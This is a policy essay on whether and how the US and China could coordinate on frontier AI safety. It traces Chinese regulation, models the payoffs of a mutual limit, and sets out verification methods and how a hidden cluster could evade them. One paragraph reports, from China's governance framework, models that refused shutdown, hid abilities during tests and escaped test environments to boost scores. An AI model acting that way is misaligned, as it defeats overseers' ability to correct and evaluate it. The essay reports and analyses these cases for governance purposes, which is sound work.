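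Some people who see China as a follower still recommend talking to it. In their view, far fewer people in China than in the United States think seriously about superintelligence, and most of those who do are academics who echo Western ideas. They conclude that Americans should be careful about the example they set, because a highly publicised national project to beat China to superintelligence would probably lead Beijing to start one too. They also favour unofficial dialogues, since Chinese officials are more likely to trust concerns that Chinese scientists have reached themselves.

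Chinese scientists were already doing their own AI safety research by 2024. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier model safety, covering subjects such as making a model unlearn dangerous knowledge or testing whether it seeks power. By September 2026, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, were also discussing AGI and safety testing in public, according to Tsinghua CISS. Much of the vocabulary still comes from abroad, but scientists who run their own experiments can discover a danger, or decide that it is exaggerated, without waiting for a Western rule.

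### How a foreign idea becomes a Chinese rule

A foreign idea usually has to get through four steps. Someone explains it in Chinese, experts use it in their own arguments, officials or a standards body write it into a draft, and regulators adopt and enforce the draft. The idea can stall or change at any step.

Deepfakes are a clear example of American work reaching Chinese experts. Sheehan found that almost every early article about them in Chinese state media cited American research. The first, in August 2018, described a project by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to detect fake videos. Later articles cited work at New York University and a fake video of Barack Obama that BuzzFeed had helped make. Chinese writers didn't need a dialogue to find any of these sources. But Sheehan doesn't trace any clause of the later rules to them, so the citations are better evidence that Chinese experts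 read American work than that regulators copied it.

The best candidate for a copied rule is China's algorithm registry, where companies must file information about software that can sway public opinion. An expert whom the Cyberspace Administration of China consulted on recommendation algorithms pointed to New York City's new directory of the algorithms that city agencies used. The public part of the Chinese registry looks a lot like that directory. Yet a Chinese legal scholar, Liu Deliang, had called for a registry in 2016, after a student died following a bogus treatment he had found through an advertisement on Baidu's search engine. The government had also long required people to register things, from construction projects to websites.

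Whatever its origin, the Chinese registry now serves a different purpose from New York's. The city's directory lets residents see how their government uses algorithms, while the Chinese one covers private companies and gives the state much more information than the public. In 2023 regulators began accepting generative AI models only once they were satisfied that the models were safe, which made registration close to a licence. That October a standards body drafted the safety tests. Objectionable material had to make up less than 4% of each training dataset, and more than 90% of a model's answers to sensitive prompts had to be acceptable.

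Many of those prompts were about politics and ideology. China could use its existing procedure to carry out a Western proposal to test models before release, but Chinese officials might use the tests mainly to check whether a model embarrasses the party. To have the intended effect, the proposal would have to state clearly which dangers the tests are meant to detect.

Experts' arguments often reach other experts but not policymakers. In May 2026, Chinese authors writing about the new talks with Washington cited the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review led by Yoshua Bengio, and pointed to Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign of how fast the risks were growing, according to a summary in Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. But Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observes that many academic debates seem to have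 little effect on policy, and that after its rules on generative AI, the CAC preferred issuing guidance through a standards committee to making new binding rules.

The process can also be slow. China's full rules on deepfakes took effect nearly four and a half years after the first state media article on the subject, although a cruder rule with labelling requirements came out after 15 months. If American regulators write a rule only after an American model has shown a new dangerous ability, a Chinese model four to eight months behind could have the same ability long before China adopts a similar rule.

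Chinese regulators can move faster when they are alarmed. They produced rules on generative AI within eight months of ChatGPT's release. But they were responding to a product, and had no finished Western rule to copy. A foreign technology can prompt a Chinese rule much sooner than a foreign law can, and Chinese and Western regulators may write similar rules because they face the same problem.

### Promises by companies

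At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies, including Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), agreed to publish plans for handling severe risks. Each company would define what level of risk was intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. In December 2024, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies signed commitments through the industry alliance that had earlier studied deepfakes for the CAC. They promised to set up safety teams, test models for dangers, be open about what the models could do and support research on frontier risks.

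The Chinese commitments clearly resemble the Seoul text, which the Chinese companies very probably had in mind. But the commitments read more like a list of good practices, and they lack the promise in the Seoul text to stop if a risk is too high. That promise matters most for catastrophic risk, because a company can have a safety team and still release a dangerous model.

Neither set of commitments is binding. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy worldwide, and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. The alliance reissued its own commitments that summer in slightly expanded form, with more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation, but DeepSeek did not join the second round. Chinese companies therefore adopted the Seoul wording within seven months without adopting the practices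 it was meant to produce.

By 2026, 13 Chinese companies had signed further commitments on the safety of AI agents, according to AI Safety in China. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes how CAICT, the think tank behind the alliance, also invites companies to submit models for safety tests, then issues certificates and publicises the results. Companies that expect to do badly can presumably stay away. In September 2026, AI Safety in China reported a staged release of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's strongest model. American companies had already limited early access to models with strong hacking skills, so Z.ai may have borrowed the practice without any regulator asking for it.

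Company safety frameworks are a closer match. In these documents, developers name dangerous abilities, describe how they will test for them, and set out what they will do if a model has them. Google DeepMind (2025) uses "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without stronger protections, and promises to add those protections before a model reaches a threshold. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published a framework with much the same structure. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that no model should cross, for dangers such as help with biological weapons, hacking and deception. The laboratory tested current models and reported that none had crossed a red line.

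The laboratory published results alongside its framework, which is more than many companies with a framework do, and AI Frontiers judged that the tests built on the best practice elsewhere. But the laboratory's framework doesn't bind DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. Western frameworks have weaknesses too. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April 2026 edition, criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

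Some Western frameworks are now backed by law. METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, traced some parts of a safety framework to California's SB 53 and others to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A Chinese company that copied such a framework would have the same text, but not the regulator who can ask why the company ignored it.

### Official lists of risks

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the Chinese document that looks most Western. A national standards committee, TC260, has published it every September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. The first edition said that a future AI that obtains resources, copies itself and seeks power could not be ruled out. Framework 2.0 added that such an AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence, and it made preventing loss of control a principle (Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping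 human control*). It also warned that AI could make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons easier to misuse. Loss of control and weapons misuse are also the dangers Western safety researchers usually put first.

The framework isn't binding. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought it could still preview technical standards and possibly regulations, because regulators in each sector are supposed to adapt its risk grades to their own fields. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the 2026 edition is also not mandatory, but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products. Nobody has published a count of the companies that follow it.

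Much of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) resembles what Western AI laboratories write. It describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. The last case closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face two months earlier. If that attack was the source, news of an American accident reached an official Chinese document far faster than any rule has. The framework also calls for work on agreed norms for catastrophic risks.

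The same document calls innovation the "first priority" and lists foreign export controls as a risk to AI safety, because they can cut off the supply of chips and software. An American negotiator could agree with its pages on loss of control and still find American policy listed among the dangers. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia, says that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them. That seems about right for experts but is less clear for regulators. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on a visit to the World AI Conference in July 2026, reported that Chinese authorities still cared mainly about content and information security and were unlikely to take up proposals about loss of control. Framework 3.0 suggests that officials have since become more willing to discuss loss of control, though it does not require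 any company to act on it.

### Where China went first

China's first binding rules on algorithms took effect more than two years before the EU AI Act, the first broad AI law in the West. If China waited for Western rules, we would expect its formal rules to have come later.

| Took effect | Measure | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms | What people read; rights of users and workers |
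| January 2023 | Chinese rules on synthetic media | Fake news, use of people's likenesses, labels |
| August 2023 | Chinese rules on generative AI | Political content, security assessments |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act, with duties phased in later | Safety and rights across many uses of AI |
| July 2026 | Chinese rules on human-like AI services | Emotional dependence, protection of minors |
| October 2026 | Interim registration of Chinese AI exports | Misuse abroad, control of key technology |

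The dates do not fully settle the question, because the European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021, four months before the CAC's first draft on algorithms, and Chinese officials could have read it. But they did not follow its design. The EU wrote one law for many uses of AI, while China regulates particular technologies as they appear, as The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains. China's rules also have aims that did not come from the EU. The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, points out that the 2023 rules tell providers and users to "adhere to core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to subvert the state.

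The 2026 rules on human-like AI are further evidence that Chinese regulators act on their own concerns. They cover services such as AI companions, which imitate a friend or partner. In the December 2025 draft, the CAC wanted providers to recognise signs of extreme distress or addiction and to remind users to take a break after two hours (Picozza, *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI*, 2026). The final version was softer overall but stricter about children, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (AI Safety in China, 2026). Western governments worried about the same products, but China brought a national rule into force without a Western one to copy.

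However, none of these rules is mainly about catastrophe, and China has much less binding law on frontier safety. AI Safety in China reports that a clause on AI in the revised Cybersecurity Law gave developers no new duties. In May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies issued a policy on AI agents that names "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, stopping and recovering from bad behaviour. This requirement is vague, since almost any company can claim to have improved. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* adds that officials have begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Tse says would be the first in the world.

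The strictest new measure on frontier models is an export control proposed on 16 October. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), it would restrict the transfer abroad of core technology for models trained on sensitive data that either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. Officials justified it partly by the need to keep AI under human control. But it would not cover open-source technology already in the public domain, so it would do little about open-weight models already released. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) interprets the interim registration duty as a way for Beijing to collect data before deciding what to license. No Chinese rule now in force seems to require a developer to show, before releasing a model in China, that the model can't help someone build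 a biological weapon.

### What China might copy instead

The export proposal resembles an American rule from January 2025, when the Biden administration moved to require licences for exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not open ones. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. The resemblance may be a coincidence, because China has controlled exports of algorithms since 2020. Still, it is a reminder that governments copy their rivals' competitive measures at least as readily as their safety measures.

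If Chinese leaders do watch Washington, they will see its safety proposals, but also Trump's rejection of "globalist regulation", chip controls meant to keep China behind, and companies racing to release stronger models. A regulator in Beijing who wants stricter tests then has to explain why China should slow down when its rival won't. The sceptics' premise that China follows Western rules therefore supports work on good rules in the United States, but it also means that bad American decisions could weaken safety in both countries.

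The United States also has little binding federal law on frontier AI for China to copy. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some Chinese experts ask why the United States keeps presenting itself as the leader on AI safety when it lacks even a basic federal framework. Others say that if Americans are truly worried, they should regulate themselves first. This objection is partly a debating point, since Chinese regulators could learn from California or the European Union, and an expert once brought them an idea from a city government. But a national government can more easily defend a burdensome limit on its companies if its main competitor has accepted one too.

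Chinese officials have also not taken up some prominent Western ideas. In September 2026 Anthropic called for independent monitors inside AI companies. The Standard notes that China has not proposed anything similar and relies on standards, security assessments and outside testing. It is too early to call this a rejection, but a foreign inspector with access to unreleased models would alarm Chinese security officials far more than a published test would.

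### Who carries the ideas

Foreign ideas reach Chinese policymakers through people. An expert brought the New York directory to the CAC's attention, and the founders of China's AI safety association had spent years in international discussions before they built it. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a report with about 40 Chinese and foreign experts for the World Internet Conference, a forum that the CAC organises. AI Safety in China says the report warned of risks to "even human survival". Because Ó hÉigeartaigh was helping to write a report for the CAC's forum, he did not have to wait for a Chinese regulator to find his work.

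Existing contacts like these are part of the reason China appears to learn without help. Without them, Chinese experts could still read Western papers, but they would have fewer chances to ask why a company chose a threshold or what went wrong in a test. Some of the borrowed ideas that sceptics treat as proof that channels are unnecessary may have come through those channels.

That does not make another channel valuable. Concordia already translates and explains in both directions, Chinese scientists read English, and officials noticed the American accidents of July 2026 without needing a dialogue to tell them. On 15 September, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was already responding to warnings from American AI researchers, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). A new dialogue that mainly presents published Western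 research would add very little.

A channel could add more by helping Chinese regulators adopt an idea sooner or in a better form. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they have an 80% chance of eventually adopting a published test for dangerous biology skills without outside help, but only a 30% chance of doing so within eight months. Irreplaceability is at most 0.2 if the test is useful whenever it is adopted, but could be as high as 0.7 if the test has to be in place before a Chinese model matches the latest American one. In the second case, the people most worth meeting would be those drafting the agent safety standard, while they can still change its tests.

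The sceptics are right about one large class of ideas, namely general principles, risk lists and methods that anyone can read. For these, a well-written paper costs less than a dialogue and reaches more people. Their argument is weaker when a rule is urgent, when its details are unpublished, or when Chinese companies would lose by following it alone. American officials would also want to know that Chinese developers were obeying a rule before they agreed to stop anything themselves, and even a perfect Chinese copy of an American rule would not show them that.

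## What a verifiable limit or pause would need from Beijing

Neither government can sensibly limit its own AI companies without some idea of what the other will do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how sure each would need to be of the other's actions.

### When a limit pays

Imagine that each country can either limit its most advanced AI or race. Give each result a score from one government's point of view (all the scores here are invented):

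- R = 10 if both countries limit.
- T = 7 if it races while the other limits.
- P = 3 if both race.
- S = 0 if it limits while the other races.

Let *q* be the chance that the other country limits. On average, limiting is then worth *q*R + (1 − *q*)S and racing is worth *q*T + (1 − *q*)P. Limiting is at least as good as racing when

*q* ≥ (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T))

P − S is how much a side loses by limiting when the other side races, and R − T is how much it gains by limiting when the other side limits too. Both are 3 here, so the threshold is 0.5.

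A government with these scores would rather nobody built the most dangerous systems than build them alone, so it will hold back if it believes its rival probably will too. A channel that raised *q* from 0.4 to 0.6 would change its decision, even without inspections.

If T rises to 12, racing alone becomes the best result. Even a government that is certain its rival has stopped would get 12 by racing and only 10 by limiting. No value of *q* makes limiting the better choice, so both countries race and get 3 each when they could have had 10. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes American laboratories as being in one too. Their leaders increasingly agree that a slowdown may be necessary, but no laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

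People who disagree about how much channels matter may be disagreeing about T. Someone who thinks superintelligence would escape any country that built it will put T below R and see distrust as the main obstacle. Someone who thinks the winner of a race to build it would dominate the world will put T above R and won't expect conversation to help much.

### What detection changes

Suppose a country that cheats is caught with probability *d*, and the other country then starts racing too, leaving the cheat with P. The average payoff from cheating falls from 12 to 12 − 9*d*. If *d* is below 2/9, or about 22%, cheating still beats an honest limit, and no amount of trust is enough. Above that, the better the inspection, the less trust a government needs.

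| Chance of detection (*d*) | Average payoff from cheating | Lowest *q* at which limiting pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | None is enough |
| 0.25 | 9.75 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 5.25 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 3.9 | 0.33 |

The table keeps S at 0, which is probably too pessimistic. If the honest country resumes racing as soon as it catches the cheat, it also gets 3 in those cases, and the threshold at *d* = 0.5 falls from 0.55 to about 0.38. But the table is too optimistic if detection comes late, because a cheat who is caught after a year may keep much of the lead. If the cheat then gets 6 instead of 3, the threshold at *d* = 0.5 is 0.75.

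The two governments may also need different amounts of inspection. A freeze would leave China behind, so Beijing might score a mutual limit at 8. At *d* = 0.5, it would then need to be about 86% sure that Washington was limiting, while Washington would need to be only 55% sure that Beijing was. Better inspection would help, as would anything that made the limit worth more to China.

Verification therefore changes how much a side can expect to gain by cheating. A channel mainly changes *q*, but it can also change what the two sides can verify, if engineers from both countries use it to develop methods they both trust. When detection is very poor, a channel matters only for developing those methods.

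### Defining what the limit covers

An agreement has to define what it forbids before anyone can check compliance. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely.

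Their draft would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing models. But DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so Chinese companies would have to agree not to train another model even that large.

Dario Amodei proposes something much looser in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Under his definition of pacing, companies could continue training and technical progress, but they would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Governments might accept pacing more readily than a ban, but it is harder to verify, because an inspector can count operations more easily than judge whether a company has taken "adequate time".

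A cap on operations also goes out of date, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same amount of computing. A model trained just under the cap in 2030 could be much more capable than one trained there today. The MIRI draft therefore also restricts research, which would require Beijing to bar some of its scientists from certain work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, points out a more basic difficulty. Even if everyone can confirm that a model stayed under a threshold, somebody still has to show that staying under it makes the world safer.

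American officials could write all these definitions without speaking to anyone in Beijing, but they couldn't learn on their own which kind of limit Chinese officials would object to least: a cap on computing, a list of forbidden abilities or a duty to test. An unofficial dialogue is well suited to finding out, because a scholar can ask about all three without offering any of them.

### Declaring chips and data centres

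The next step is to list where the chips are. The MIRI draft would forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips) outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The number is low because a small hidden cluster could exceed the cap. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 chips would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, but 1,000 chips would need 12 days. Inspectors who overlooked one modest building could miss a forbidden training run.

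Foreign governments can do part of this search themselves. Scher and colleagues suggest combining supply-chain records with intelligence, public information and signs of heavy power use. New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make the most advanced chips. But chips smuggled into China won't appear in an honest seller's records. In November, The Straits Times described scrutiny of alleged smuggling of top Nvidia chips. Records of chips made in Chinese factories are in China. A reasonably complete list would require Beijing to make companies report their chips and to let inspectors visit unreported sites.

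A looser limit would need less from Beijing. Baker and colleagues consider rules for large-scale computing, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for several months. Verification methods good enough for that purpose could miss a serious breach of the MIRI treaty, because two thousand chips running for two months would perform about 10^25 operations, ten times the treaty's cap. They add that governments might in practice set the line higher, at hundreds of thousands of chips, because frontier companies were already approaching that scale in early 2025. A site of that size would be very hard to hide from satellites.

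Neither kind of limit would withdraw models that are already public. Baker and colleagues warn that most of their methods can't verify rules about small-scale use, so a terrorist running a downloaded Chinese model on a few chips would fall outside almost any such agreement.

### Checking what the chips are doing

A satellite image may show that a data centre exists, but not whether it is training a forbidden model or answering questions about homework. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement and divide the real work into four tasks:

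- confirm that the declared models were produced in the way their developers claim;
- confirm that those models have the properties that the rules require;
- account for all the computing done in known data centres;
- make sure that nobody has a hidden data centre, or many scattered chips working together.

A party that cheats will choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 90% of cheating in known data centres but only 20% in hidden ones, a careful cheat will build a hidden one, so the chance of detection, *d*, is 20%. In the invented example, that is too low for any agreement to hold.

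Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks. The methods and weaknesses in the table below are from their paper. The last column follows from where the equipment and staff are located.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | What it needs from Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log what they run, for confidential analysis | Unsolved security problems; untrusted suppliers | Approved chips in Chinese data centres |
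| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with what the operator declared | Strongest versions need new hardware | Access, and devices that both sides have vetted |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate how much work the chips did | Unsolved technical problems | Access, and a small computing cluster that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report breaches in confidence | Few people may know, and they may be loyal | Legal protection for staff |
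| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | People may lie well | Permission to question staff |
| National intelligence | Spies, hacking and intercepted communications | Hard to show the evidence to others | Nothing |

Several weak layers of verification can be strong together. If each of the six layers had only a 20% chance of catching a cheat, independently of the others, at least one would catch it about 74% of the time. In practice the layers may not be independent, because a state that controls the building, the staff and the local police could defeat several at once.

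Baker and colleagues think that the three layers based on people could give some assurance with little preparation, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Someone still has to design the network taps, build small clusters that both sides can guard, and make server enclosures that reveal tampering. Baker and colleagues expect investment, pilot projects and deliberate attempts to break the designs to determine whether governments have working tools when they need them or only a few untested ideas. Their paper had not been through formal peer review.

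Scher and colleagues sound more confident. They believe their treaty would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments implemented it now, though new methods of developing AI could weaken it. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* similarly argues that inspectors working alongside laboratory and data centre staff could make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide.

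These assessments differ less than they seem to. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to have continuous physical access to the chips at first, to make up for the tamper-resistant chips that engineers would still be developing. An early limit is therefore possible, but it would be far more intrusive than a later one. Beijing would probably find foreign inspectors stationed beside Chinese chips the hardest part to accept.

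Chinese inspectors would want the same access to American laboratories, which Washington might find just as hard to grant. MIRI's paper acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information. Explaining in September why he would not slow down, Trump said of American AI, "I'm not looking to open it up" (CBS News).

Whistleblowing would be particularly difficult in China, because the security ministry already warns citizens about foreigners who pay them for information. An engineer in Hangzhou who told a foreign inspector about a secret cluster could easily be charged with espionage. Chinese law would have to protect that engineer, and people would have to trust that protection, which no foreign government can arrange alone.

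The limit that the laboratories now discuss most, on automated research in which AI systems design their own successors, would depend heavily on these human methods. Monitoring under the MIRI scheme starts by checking whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one. AI agents doing research are running existing models, so that check alone would not detect them. Inspectors would have to find out what the agents were working on by talking to staff or examining the agents' code.

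Joint technical work matters most for the devices. Chinese officials would suspect even an excellent American network tap of copying secrets to the National Security Agency, and Americans would have the same worry about a Chinese tap. Engineers from both countries therefore need to inspect the design, try to break it and agree on who may open it. They could do much of this on an ordinary test cluster without exchanging secrets about frontier models, which makes it a much safer project for a channel than comparing results from dangerous-capability tests.

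### Judging a suspected breach

A single alarm would not prove that a country is cheating. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it is, and that a sensor raises an alarm 80% of the time when a country is cheating and 10% of the time when it isn't. After an alarm, the chance of cheating is only about 30%. If a second, independent method with the same accuracy also raises an alarm, the chance rises to about 77%. A surge on a power meter could come from a secret training run, a cooling fault or poor calibration, and a government that punished every surge would soon destroy the agreement.

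Each government can analyse the evidence itself and would insist on doing so, but the accused country has the maintenance records and the staff who can explain the surge. A channel between technical people could therefore save an agreement. An American engineer who had worked on the meters with Chinese colleagues would know which faults were common and which explanations made no sense. A country that was cheating could also use the channel to offer plausible excuses, so inspectors would still need to see the equipment.

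A treaty can reduce the need for proof by treating a refusal to cooperate as a breach, as Baker and colleagues note nuclear inspectors can do. Someone must still decide whether a country has broken the agreement. In nuclear cases, the inspecting agency mostly refers suspected breaches to states through the UN Security Council, where China and the United States both have a veto. MIRI's draft gives the decision to an executive council whose first members would be China and the United States. Neither body could find China in breach over its objection, so each government would have to decide for itself whether to stay in the agreement.

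### Responding to a breach

Washington can respond without Beijing's permission. Scher and colleagues list sanctions, visa bans and export controls among the possible responses, and would allow countries to disrupt a dangerous project if necessary. Sanctions might well deter a small country. But physically disrupting a Chinese data centre would risk war with a nuclear power, so Beijing might doubt that anyone would do it.

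The most believable threat is to start racing again, which is the punishment in the game above. It works only if the honest country can resume before the cheat has gained much, so a pause would have to leave both countries able to restart quickly. For example, a laboratory that had moved its training team to safety work could resume sooner than one that had broken the team up. Keeping that ability to restart would disappoint anyone who wanted a pause to last for decades, as researchers at MIRI think it might have to.

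Some chip designs could enforce the rules directly by blocking forbidden work. Baker and colleagues advise caution, such as requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Chinese officials would otherwise see the chips as a way for the United States to turn off their data centres.

### Who wants a limit

Support for slowing AI development has grown a lot in the American AI industry. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The tools would have to verify that a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time, according to Fortune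 (2026).

But their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asks for the means to slow down because no company or country can do it alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. It does not ask for a pause, and its signatories could disagree completely about when to use those means.

Amodei went further in September. He thought AI progress needed to slow down because of AI's growing role in building new AI and the attack on Hugging Face. He also thought that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed first putting independent evaluators inside each company, then having companies in democracies coordinate, and finally having democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He attached conditions to the last step because compliance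 would be hard to verify.

In November, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He proposed American laws, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and wanted to coordinate with China without loosening export controls.

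The September essay also asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Beijing objected to that combination. Two days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The Global Times, a state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026) quotes both, along with Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who asked what cooperation would look like if America wants China's help with safety while denying it the chips to work at the frontier.

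The reply doesn't prove that Beijing would reject every limit. Guo also said that all parties should work together, and in November Xi asked for closer coordination on risk. But neither the September agreement nor China's account of the Shenzhen meeting contains a limit on training, and Beijing can support cooperation in general without giving anything up. Beijing would learn much more about American intentions, and reveal more about its own, if someone proposed a limit without new chip controls attached.

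Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". At the Geneva talks, they dismissed worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical. That view may have changed, since Xi now talks about loss of control. Their suspicion of American proposals has probably changed less, because American chip controls have continued to expand.

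Some Americans also expect a trap. The same newspaper reports that China has pleaded that it was behind in order to win concessions, and that Washington came to believe its agreements on Chinese membership of the World Trade Organization and on cybersecurity had disadvantaged American companies. A limit that gave China time to catch up before taking effect would look like another such agreement.

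Trump's refusal is the more immediate obstacle. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", a clear statement that T is greater than R. At the end of Xi's visit, Trump told reporters that America was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or more, well above the measured gap. He has since changed his position on guardrails but has not proposed a limit on development.

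American voters seem more willing. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an early October poll in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slow. Many of the 64% may be thinking of jobs or electricity bills, and few have had to say what they would give China in return for a slowdown. Kyle Chan thinks an arms-control treaty is very unlikely for now, and he seems to be right. A narrower deal, such as a duty to run certain tests before releasing a model, would require less of both governments and could still let engineers practise verification.

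### Could inspection replace trust?

Inspection exists because governments don't trust each other, so a limit may be possible without the personal trust that defenders of channels consider essential. If both countries are frightened enough and the inspectors are good enough, negotiators who dislike each other can still sign. In the invented example, a 90% chance of detection makes a limit worthwhile even for a government that thinks its rival will probably cheat.

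Fear can also produce cooperation before trust develops. Baker and colleagues cite the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Cuban missile crisis as events that produced quick and deep cooperation, even between rivals. A lethal AI accident might do the same, and officials who had ignored every dialogue would suddenly want an agreement and a way to verify compliance.

This is a good objection to dialogues that mainly try to make people like each other. It is weaker against joint technical work, because fear doesn't give governments a tested network tap. If the technical layers were still easy to evade after a disaster, governments would have to rely on interviews, spies and inspectors, and a frightened government may be especially reluctant to let foreigners into its laboratories. AI Frontiers compares a secret training run to a plane trying to take off without air-traffic control noticing.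 The comparison works well for known data centres, but a cheat would use one that other governments didn't know about.

Inspection also requires a limited kind of trust. Each side has to accept that the devices do what their designers say and that inspectors aren't stealing models. Engineers can establish this by testing the equipment, without being friends or thinking well of the other government. A limit therefore needs contact between chip designers, security engineers and the people who run data centres. Few of them attend conferences on AI ethics, and a new dialogue without them would do little to make a limit possible.

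The two governments could set up such a project themselves, perhaps through the dialogue they agreed to in September, and an unofficial version would then add much less. So far neither government has announced such a project. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected in November would not be enough, because tests can measure how dangerous a model is but can't detect whether another is hidden somewhere.

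### Could pressure on chip supplies replace consent?

The United States could also try to limit Chinese AI without Beijing's agreement by cutting off China's access to chips. The 16 November rule on remote access was a step in this direction, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries opposed it. *America First*, an essay written after the employees' letter, examines whether the United States could control the pace of AI progress by itself, because coordination is only necessary if China might otherwise overtake the United States.

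According to Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, stopping further export controls is very important to China, and it might offer something in return. But China also has leverage. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes that China could bring back controls on rare earths, and that its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. Both Xi and Trump have reason to protect a trade truce that runs until January.

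Pressure has other weaknesses as a substitute for consent. It can reduce the number of chips China gets, but it can't show what China does with the chips it has. It gives Chinese companies a reason to hide clusters, which makes the list of data centres less complete. It also limits only China, so American laboratories would still be racing each other. If the first dangerous system is likely to be American, slowing China down would not prevent it.

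Other countries would eventually matter too. Scher and colleagues guess that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without wider enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. Chip controls are more useful here, because if the United States and China agreed on a limit, they could jointly deny chips to anyone who ignored it and would have much less reason to undermine each other's controls.

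America could also use chips as a reward. Baker and colleagues suggest that if America could verify how Chinese customers used its chips, it could sell more of them and still prevent the military uses it fears. A mutual limit would then be worth more to Beijing than a freeze that left it permanently short of hardware, which would answer Lee's question. But the sales would be risky, because a country that broke the agreement after buying the chips could race much faster than before, so Washington would want inspection to be working before the first shipment.

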